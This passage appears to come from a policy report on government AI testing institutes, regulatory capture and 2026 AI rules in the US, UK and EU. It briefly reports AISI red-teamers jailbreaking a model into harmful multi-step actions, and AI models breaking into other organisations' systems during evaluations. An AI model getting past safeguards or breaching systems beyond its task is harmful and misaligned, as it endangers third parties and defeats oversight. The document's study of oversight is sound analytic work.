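| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. Lack of money can't fully explain this division of work, because Canada is rich and there is no record of it running a model in any exercise.

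The EU AI Office ran cyber tests in the third exercise, but there is no record that it helped design them. A regulator that only knows how to run other people's tests may not notice when a test measures the wrong thing. This weakness matters more at the Office than at AISI or CAISI because the Office has legal power over developers and they do not.

The third exercise shows why the split can matter. Automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model that did the scoring, and in most risk categories they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring. The records can't show that their lack of control caused the errors, and no Indian institute took part.

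The published reports behind this evidence may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Canada and Kenya may also have chosen their roles. Under the framework, independence includes the ability to run tests, so its conclusion follows partly from its definitions.

The exercises are also better evidence of the institutes' independence from each other than of their independence from developers. The first exercise and the multilingual tests in the second used open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw. With unreleased models, even AISI controls only the design and part of the means, which puts it closer to dependent innovation. In the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, control over the design alone never gave researchers more than partial independence.

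### CAISSI and the White House

The American centre's main difficulties in 2026 were with its own government. Chris Fall became director after Collin Burns was dismissed in April, but resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no stated reason for his resignation. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in.

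The centre had also stopped publishing its research, although it had released its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI that summer. In August, Congress began asking about the lack of publications. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), attributed this to two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

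Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Outsiders can see that the centre stopped publishing, but they couldn't detect an altered finding without the original to compare it with. The public evidence is therefore stronger for muting than for altering, though the centre may have stopped publishing for other reasons, such as losing staff or doing more classified work. Burns's dismissal is also hard to interpret, because it could have been about policy, a past job at Anthropic or something else.

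If the centre found that developers' own checks were failing, the finding would embarrass the White House officials to whom the centre now informally reports. In September President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government may also let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. However, the administration does not oppose every requirement. Its AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

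Others argue that moving closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because a finding is useless if nobody with power hears it. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that industry sources had described the centre as "sidelined" before the change. A small office with no permanent director can't easily get a minister's attention by itself.

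In May 2026 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and two months later the institute moved into the Cabinet Office. AISI is far better funded than its American counterpart and has kept publishing. So an institute can work closely with a head of government and still publish, and the White House could benefit from the American centre's advice without stopping its publications.

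The new arrangement is harder to defend because it is informal. A formal reporting line could come with rules about who may see a draft and who may change it. With an informal one, if someone calls a tester to ask for softer wording, the tester may not know whether the caller has the authority to ask, and Congress may never learn of the call.

Developers don't appear to have asked for the centre's silence. By August, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may have valued the tests, or preferred a cooperative federal tester to stricter oversight by someone else. Either way, OpenAI had little to gain from a centre that could not publicly confirm that the company's models were safe.

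### Evaluators outside government

Private evaluators might seem safer if governments can silence their own testers. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies and give them employee-like privileges and access to models before release. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation business, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

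Evaluators embedded in a company could learn things that AISI can't, because they might see the training data, the early test failures and the arguments about whether to release a model.

But Boeing's designees on the 737 MAX had that kind of access too, and some still did not report the simulator result. An embedded AI evaluator who depends on the developer for access, and perhaps for pay, would also lack the protection of a nuclear inspector, who works for the government and has a legal right of entry.

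Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers largely control evaluations, including what evaluators test, who pays them and what they publish. They report that tensions over publishing had already arisen under the new arrangements. Several of the researchers work for organisations that promote or provide independent evaluation, so they have an interest in stronger demand for it. But their concern about payment fits the evidence from Gujarat's pollution audits.

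A testing organization that doesn't charge AI companies can still depend on them for other support. METR, a nonprofit that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, receives free computing credits from AI companies it works with, according to Hatheway. METR publishes its findings, but some of its work would be harder without those credits.

Hatheway proposes a network of testing laboratories at universities and nonprofits, with money from governments and philanthropists. This would make it harder for any one funder to silence them all. But companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, so the laboratories would be expensive to equip and staff. They would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

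American states have started to regulate private evaluators:

- California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state approve evaluators who show expertise and independence. It doesn't require any developer to use one.
- Connecticut created a pilot programme in May 2026, under which the state can select up to five evaluators.
- Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

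The Illinois law goes furthest because it makes audits compulsory, so a developer can't avoid a bad result by skipping one. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, so the law may achieve little if developers choose and pay their auditors. A state could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on developers, although it might have only a few qualified auditors to choose from.

Private evaluators may also be subject to political control. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require an assessment every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISSI. An earlier draft of another bill would have given CAISSI most of the licensing. An administration that wanted favourable assessments could then refuse a licence to a troublesome evaluator, without changing any reports.

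### Capture, dependence or political control

AISI chooses its own tests and publishes some unwelcome results. Its main problem is that it depends on developers to hand over their models voluntarily, and in September 2026 it lost access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. The main threat to CAISI's independence is political control. Its directors left within months of starting, it stopped publishing, and its staff reportedly answer to people whose policies its findings could reflect badly on.

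The evidence for capture is weaker. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires evidence that the industry acted to turn an institute away from the public interest, and none of the episodes from 2026 provides it. The request to keep models from AISI came from the White House, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more support. Shared careers and regular contact could still have influenced which dangers the testers take seriously, but nobody could detect that from the reports they chose to publish.

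Political control of the centre could also be a form of industry capture. In Stigler's theory, an industry wins over the politicians, and the officials follow. That would be the case here if the White House silenced the centre because developers had asked it to. Letters or meeting records could prove it, so the questions from Congress matter even if they don't lead the centre to resume publishing.

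Weak powers make both institutes more vulnerable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) judges accountability by whether an overseer can see what is happening, demand an explanation and impose consequences. It rates the FDA's oversight of medical devices that use AI as strong, partly because the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. The ratings are one person's judgement, but AISI and CAISI plainly cannot impose consequences.

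The two problems need different remedies. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish results within a set period, for example 90 days, would protect CAISI from White House pressure. They would do little for AISI, which can't publish results about models it hasn't received. A British right to demand models would help, but if the American government told a company not to comply, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments.

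## Interviews and text studies on who informs AI rules

Officials learn about AI models from developers, lobbyists, academics and campaigners as well as from AISI and CAISI, so a government test helps only where the other sources left something out or got it wrong. Researchers have studied these other sources by interviewing policy experts, counting citations in letters to agencies and reading transcripts of Senate hearings. None of these studies measured how much government tests contribute, but they show which gaps the tests might fill.

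### What policy experts say about industry influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. The researchers showed interviewees a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI in the United States.

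| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Information management (withholding facts or releasing them selectively) | 9 |
| Status (policymakers deferring to people they look up to) | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
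| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |

The revolving door and four other channels came up in three to six interviews each.

Wagner's theory of information capture is mostly about companies that overwhelm officials with information, but that problem came up in only one interview. The experts were more worried that AI companies tell officials too little. They mentioned that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies keep their training data secret. Government testing can't do much about either complaint, but it can check companies' claims about what a finished model can or can't do.

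Testing could also weaken companies' influence over the agenda, since an institute that chooses its own tests may find a danger that no company had raised. But the institute will find only the dangers it looks for. One AI ethics researcher complained that attention to chatbots and image generators let policymakers ignore AI in policing, surveillance and the military. An institute that mostly tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons would not bring those uses to policymakers' attention.

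Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, which matches Carpenter and Moss's idea of corrosive capture. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, the danger Stigler emphasised. One of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

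The experts gave conflicting evidence on whether technical expertise in government helps. Grantmakers at the foundation recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing adverts by race. They said companies had broken some long-standing rules online for as long as ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. The former congressional staffer observed that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. The staffer also thought that extra technical staff in Congress sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. Companies had paid for some of these positions. The staff may have talked politicians out of bad ideas, or they may have absorbed the industry's view of what was reasonable.

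Wei and colleagues recommend building technical capacity in government, but their interviews can't show how well it would work. The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much influence it gave companies. Showing interviewees a list of channels may also have prompted them to mention some they would not have thought of. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and interviewed nobody from a regulator, who could have described what information an agency used. AISI and its American counterpart were only about three months old at the time, so the experts could hardly have judged their effect.

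### What businesses put in their comments

Before an American federal agency issues a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, and consider them. The comments are a written record of what different groups told the agency, so researchers don't need to rely on anyone's memory.

Tran and colleagues studied 40 dockets on AI (the public files for proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. This left 2,664 comments.

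Four people labelled the citations in six comments to check that they agreed on what counted as a citation, and then the team labelled another 101 documents. The AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted citations from the whole collection, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. When checked against the labelled documents, it found about 90% of the sentences that cited something, and about 82% of the sentences it picked out did cite something. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites.

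Long comments cite more than short ones, so the researchers adjusted for length. Their estimates imply:

expected citations = 4.01 × r × (L / L₀)^1.26

Here L is the number of words in the comment, L₀ is a typical length, and r compares each kind of commenter with businesses. Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4.

| Commenter | r | Expected citations at typical length |
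|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses but far more legal and government sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, so looking at companies alone understates how much evidence the industry supplies.

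Companies supplied less technical material in their comments than others did. This counts against comments as a means of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with such material. But a company can give an agency valuable information without citing anything. If a developer mentioned in one sentence that its unreleased model had failed an internal safety test, the study would count no evidence, although nobody else could have told the agency. This is also the kind of information that a testing institute is best placed to verify.

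In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of all self-citations (citations to work by the commenter's own organisation). These 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. A testing institute could rerun some of the unreviewed experiments before a regulator relied on them.

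### Private contact before the public proposal

Comments arrive after an agency has drafted its proposal, when it may already have settled the main questions. One European interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study thought the stage before drafting might matter most, because it determines what the law will look like.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined the period before the EPA proposed its limits on toxic air pollution. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, the agency spent an average of almost four years on each rule before publishing a proposal. During that time it had an average of 178 contacts per rule with outside groups, more than twice the number of comments it later received. It had 170 times as many contacts with industry as with public interest groups, and ten times as many as with state regulators. If those were the only three groups,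 the average rule involved about 161 contacts with industry, 16 with state regulators and one with a public interest group.

These contacts don't prove that industry got the rules it wanted. The EPA needed to know how factories worked, and the companies that ran them were the obvious source. But a study of the comments alone would have missed most of the discussion. Wei and colleagues cite similar figures for AI. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year.

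An agency that can test a model itself has less need to ask the developer what the model does, but testing also brings the agency into frequent contact with the developer. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) points to binding rules on contact between government and industry as a way to manage conflicts of interest. A public log of meetings would let outsiders see who was meeting whom without stopping testers from talking to the developer's engineers.

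### Whether evidence changes the rule

According to Tran and colleagues, Topazian, McGinty and Hearne (2024) surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. This is encouraging for testing institutes, which produce both. But former officials may prefer to remember being persuaded by data rather than by a call from a politician, and we can't tell from a survey whether their memories are accurate.

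The text of federal rules suggests that agencies acknowledge many more comments than they act on. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues describe the results, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies want a record they can defend in court, where a judge may strike down a rule if the agency ignored the comments.

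A regulator could cite a government test report for the same reason. If AISI's findings appeared in the explanation of a future AI rule, this would show that the regulator had read them, but not that they had changed the rule. The remaining third of Love's citations also need caution, because an agency may have changed the text for some other reason.

*DOCKET* (2026) compared the wording of comments with that of proposed and final rules. An AI model sorted 1,000 matched sets of a comment, a proposed provision and a final provision:

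| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| The final rule used wording from the comment | 13.8% |
| The final rule met the concern in the agency's own words | 15.8% |
| Same topic, but no evidence of influence | 35.0% |
| The agency rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

A human checker confirmed only 80% of the cases in the top row, so the true share is probably nearer 11%. The first two rows still add up to about 30%. This is close to the result in Love's study, where a third of citations came with a change, although the two studies measured different things.

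The same two kinds of influence were much more common for provisions that agencies added (58%) than for provisions they modified (about 23%). Something must have persuaded the agencies to add provisions that were absent from their proposals, and comments are a likely reason. The difference may not mean that evidence will matter more for AI, where most rules will be new, because a new rule that an agency has already drafted in full might be no easier to change than an old one.

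*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examines EPA rules one obligation at a time, which can reveal small changes that comparing whole rules would miss. Tran and colleagues count it among the studies that find at best a weak link between what commenters ask for and what the final rule contains.

Companies did better with the SEC, the American financial regulator. In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied letters about the SEC's corporate governance rules. They found that the SEC was more likely to cite letters from public companies, and that these letters led to material changes. Most of the letters favoured managers, and the changes disadvantaged shareholders. This is compatible with Love's results, because a group can lose most of its arguments but win those it cares about most.

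It is hard to tell from these studies whether an agency responded to the evidence in a comment or to the power of its sender. The SEC might have acted on companies' letters because they contained facts it lacked, or because it expected the companies to sue. If agencies were responding to the facts, government testing could reduce the companies' advantage. If they feared lawsuits, testing would help mainly by giving them better evidence to defend a stricter rule in court.

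### Safety research and voluntary standards

Politicians also learn about AI from witnesses at hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of recordings from six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 with 21 witnesses. Leach looked for recurring ideas about what AI is and how government should treat it. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and they used their accounts of AI's past and future to argue for some kinds of regulation and dismiss others as infeasible or even anti-American.

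This kind of analysis depends heavily on the reader's judgement. Leach thinks AI models copy rather than understand, so a reader who took warnings about their abilities more seriously might interpret the same testimony differently. The transcripts also can't show which arguments the senators believed.

Leach cites Schneider's (2024) argument that politicians give the industry undue influence if they believe that only people who fully understand a technology can regulate it. Government testers could weaken that influence by offering politicians another source of expertise. But the testers could also reinforce the belief if politicians came to think that they must wait for more tests before passing any law.

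Yew and Judge (2025) are more critical of safety research itself. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, *Anti-Regulatory AI* shows that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest this might happen when a developer publishes its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in 2023, and policymakers treat it as the starting point for regulation. One think tank executive thought such announcements essentially set the agenda, though Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

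Government tests could have the same effect. If an institute reports that a company's safeguards have improved, the company can argue that voluntary cooperation is working and that a law is unnecessary. CAISSI's tasks include helping industry develop voluntary standards, so its research may be used in those standards even if nobody at the centre opposes regulation.

But safety research has supported binding law too. The EU's power to demand a model for evaluation would be of little use if nobody knew how to evaluate one, and auditors will need something to measure in the audits Illinois will require. European officials spent years developing a road test for diesel cars before governments made it compulsory. A voluntary standard can likewise give legislators a tested method to make compulsory later, so Yew and Judge's concern applies most where nobody has the power or the wish to make it compulsory.

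Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so developers' public statements are a poor guide to whether they would accept government testing.

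## Whether test results have changed AI rules

Government tests leave a much thinner paper trail than comment letters, because the institutes share many findings privately. But most of the laws, orders and codes on frontier AI are public, so it is possible to work backwards from each of them and look for signs of the tests. Five questions help:

1. Does the document cite a government test result?
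2. Do its requirements match something that government testers found?
3. Did the finding come early enough to influence the drafting?
4. What reasons did officials give?
5. What else could explain the requirements?

None of the answers is enough by itself to show that a test changed a rule. An agency could cite a test that had no effect on its rule, as agencies often do with public comments. If a law requires developers to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, its drafters could have got the idea from AISI, a developer's report or a newspaper. The best proof would be drafts of the rule from before and after a test, with a note from the official who made the change. Nobody appears to have published such a record for an AI rule.

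On the public evidence, no government test has clearly changed a binding rule for AI developers in general. Experience of testing has probably improved some voluntary guidance, and a test may have helped trigger an American order against one company.

### Guidance that the testers wrote

Testing should have the most influence on guidance that the testing institutes write themselves. In July 2024 the American institute published draft guidance, NIST AI 800-1, on preventing the misuse of AI models. It advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model and to measure that risk before release. The institute signed its first access agreements a month later, so its own tests of unreleased models can't have influenced this draft.

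A second draft followed in January 2025, after the institute had tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before their release. It went into more detail on how to evaluate models and on cyber, chemical and biological risks. The timing and content are consistent with the tests having influenced the draft, but the public comments the institute received on the first draft could also explain the changes.

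The link between testing and guidance is closer for NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests that CAISI published in January 2026. It covers choosing tests, running them and reporting the results, which CAISI's staff had been doing for more than a year. The testers worked in the same small office as the people who wrote the draft, so their experience very likely influenced it. Margaret Pittman's standard for whooping cough vaccine came about in a similar way, but manufacturers could not ignore the vaccine laboratory as easily as developers can ignore CAISI's guidance.

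### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government secrets, decides which models qualify.

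The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Its only binding instructions are to government agencies, for example to strengthen the defences of federal computer systems.

The order doesn't cite a test by CAISI, AISI or anyone else. It mentions only that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Its focus on cyberattacks matches what AISI had found when it tested Claude Mythos Preview that spring. But if CAISI's tests had prompted the order, CAISI would probably have a large part in the new system. The order never names CAISI, and it gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only an advisory role.

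The idea of government review was also older than the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that some of the order's tasks resemble those in a 2023 order by President Biden that Trump later rescinded. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

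### Anthropic's announcement or the government's tests

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos probably did more than any government test to bring about the order. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that plans for a new directive followed the announcement in April. Soon after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model.

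AISI's results, published within a week, may have made it harder for sceptical officials to dismiss Anthropic's claims as marketing. American agencies may have run secret tests that had the same effect. But officials learned of the danger because Anthropic told them about it and, unusually, held back the model. If Anthropic had released the model without comment, government testers might have warned officials themselves, though they would have depended on Anthropic for early access.

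CAISI's three new access agreements came in May, between the Mythos announcement and the order. Axios called them a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. The agreements could have helped produce the order, but worry about Mythos is at least as likely to have led to both.

The order's 30-day access period, one of its most important terms, came out of political bargaining. Trump refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because he thought it might weaken America's lead over China. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the earlier version asked for access 90 days before release, and that aides then cut this to 30 days and made few other substantive changes.

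A month leaves little time for full red teaming or for fixing problems afterwards, going by the timings AISI gave in 2024. An official who had run such tests could have argued for a longer period on those grounds, but there is no public sign that anyone's testing experience affected the choice.

### An order that followed a test within days

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration took a much more forceful step when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. According to the University of Surrey, the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

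The government's concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that AISI found one on 9 June. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote that testers needed only a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions from Fable 5. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several harmful steps in a row.

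AISI's finding came three days before the order and matches the government's concern. But the Wall Street Journal traced the order to Amazon, whose researchers had also got potentially dangerous information out of Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Bessent about it. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns.

If that is right, the government may have acted on a company's test and used its own experts to check it, much as American regulators did after university researchers found Volkswagen's excess emissions. Those researchers had no stake in the car industry, but Amazon has invested in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models and makes models of its own. An agency that can't check such a report has to guess how much those interests affected it.

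Anthropic called the flaw minor and said rival models had it too. It warned that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but AISI's results give the argument some support. Its testers had got past every system's safeguards by the end of 2025, so a general rule against releasing any model with a known jailbreak would ban almost all of them. A workable rule would have to set limits on how easy a jailbreak can be and how much harm it can allow, and testers are best placed to suggest those limits.

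The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The withdrawal letter referred to his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches someone who should not have it, so the evaluation may not have involved testing the models. The letter is still one of the few official documents on frontier AI that cite a government assessment, and it lifted a restriction. The department did not follow it with a rule for other developers.

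### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It showed the framework to a select group of companies but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*), and it was still unpublished the next day (CBS News, 2026).

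Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition. Developers reportedly have to submit a nearly launch-ready version, and various officials, rather than one agency, review it.

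Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, even though government testers at CAISI and AISI had reported days earlier that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, could complete the same simulated network attack as Mythos. The drafters may have had practical reasons, since a voluntary American framework can't oblige a Chinese company to submit a model early, and agencies can download open-weight models after release. But a developer could also avoid the review by releasing its model's weights.

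Under the framework, test results on the classified benchmark determine which models the government asks to review. This applies a rule to each model, as a breathalyser test applies the drink-driving limit to each driver, but it doesn't use the results to write a better rule. The public can't see how the NSA chose its threshold for AI models.

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the group argues that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the standing to catch a mistake. If a flaw in the benchmark let models cheat, for example, the NSA would use the same flawed scores to choose its threshold and to judge each model against it, so its decisions would look consistent even if they were wrong.

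The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, though government agencies would still make the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. The research centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. They do work for the Defense Department and the agencies whose methods they would be checking. The federation presents this as an advantage, but it would make the centres less independent of the government than of developers. An extra assessor would also take time, though it could check the benchmark once instead of reviewing every model during the 30 days.

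Others worry about how the government might use its discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that officials could "weaponize" the policy against companies they are in a dispute with, such as Anthropic. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency in charge whose decisions outsiders can see and question.

Participation is voluntary, so a poor framework might deter developers. The Congressional Research Service warned that the order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or reviews were too short to find the risks.

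### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

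According to a report in the Chinese newspaper 新京报, *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026), each company promised to set up controls that stop its models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways, a team to run those controls, an independent outside reviewer, and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. Trump described the agreement as morally binding, but it has no penalties.

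The promise about break-ins matches what had gone wrong over the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during the companies' own evaluations, and AISI had a similar incident in July. So the accord probably resulted more from accidents during testing, mostly at companies, than from anything the tests were meant to measure.

In early December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies have to hire outside auditors by 31 December and will deal with control standards and board reviews in January. The companies will choose their own auditors, as companies did in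 Gujarat.

Congress could still turn some of this into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify models.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but it would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
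- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would connect testing to rules most directly, because the department that tested models would also set standards for them. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published principles that give federal testing a role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). These proposals show that some legislators value government testing, but they don't show that a particular test result persuaded them.

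### Britain's missing law

Britain planned to turn AISI's expertise into law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After winning, it repeated the aim more cautiously in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

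The UK's AI bill has been repeatedly delayed. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought a draft could appear by April or May 2026 if the government began consulting in October, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*. The law firm TLT (2026) reported that the 2026 King's Speech included powers for "sandboxing", which lets companies test AI products in real settings under supervision. But sandboxing mainly helps companies introduce products, and Britain still has no law on frontier models.

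In evidence to Parliament in July 2026, ministers said that expertise should come first and regulation later. That order is reasonable for a new institute, but AISI has already tested dozens of models, so a lack of expertise is no longer a convincing reason to delay regulation. The government may also want to attract investment from AI companies and avoid a dispute with Washington, and better tests would not remove either concern.

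AISI's success may have weakened the case for a law. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker praised AISI as something Britain was doing well and opposed a single AI regulator. The speaker wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and balance them against growth. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, whose title refers to the new prime minister, Ritchie disagrees with people who think AISI already provides enough protection, because AISI can only advise.

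In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex. The first power would protect testers' access to models, and the other two would let the regulator act on their findings.

One drawback of the proposal is that developers might stop speaking freely to AISI's staff if the same people could block a release. The government could reduce this problem by leaving the testing to AISI and the decisions to the new regulator, but developers would still know that AISI passed on what it learned.

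A developer could also respond to strict conditions by keeping its model out of Britain. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* notes that Britain depends on commercial relationships that others can change or end. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. In June the American export order had already cut British hospitals and companies off from Fable 5 without warning. However, Britain is a large market, so leaving it would cost a developer money.

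AISI's tests may have had a modest effect on British policy outside legislation. TLT reports that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator issued a joint statement on the cyber risks of frontier models in the weeks after AISI tested Mythos. The timing is consistent with AISI's influence, but Anthropic's announcement alone could have prompted the statement, since it had alarmed financial officials in Washington without AISI's help.

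### The European Union's law came first

The European Union wrote its rules first. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, a month after AISI opened and before the EU AI Office existed, so no government test of an unreleased model could have had much influence on the act's rules for general-purpose models.

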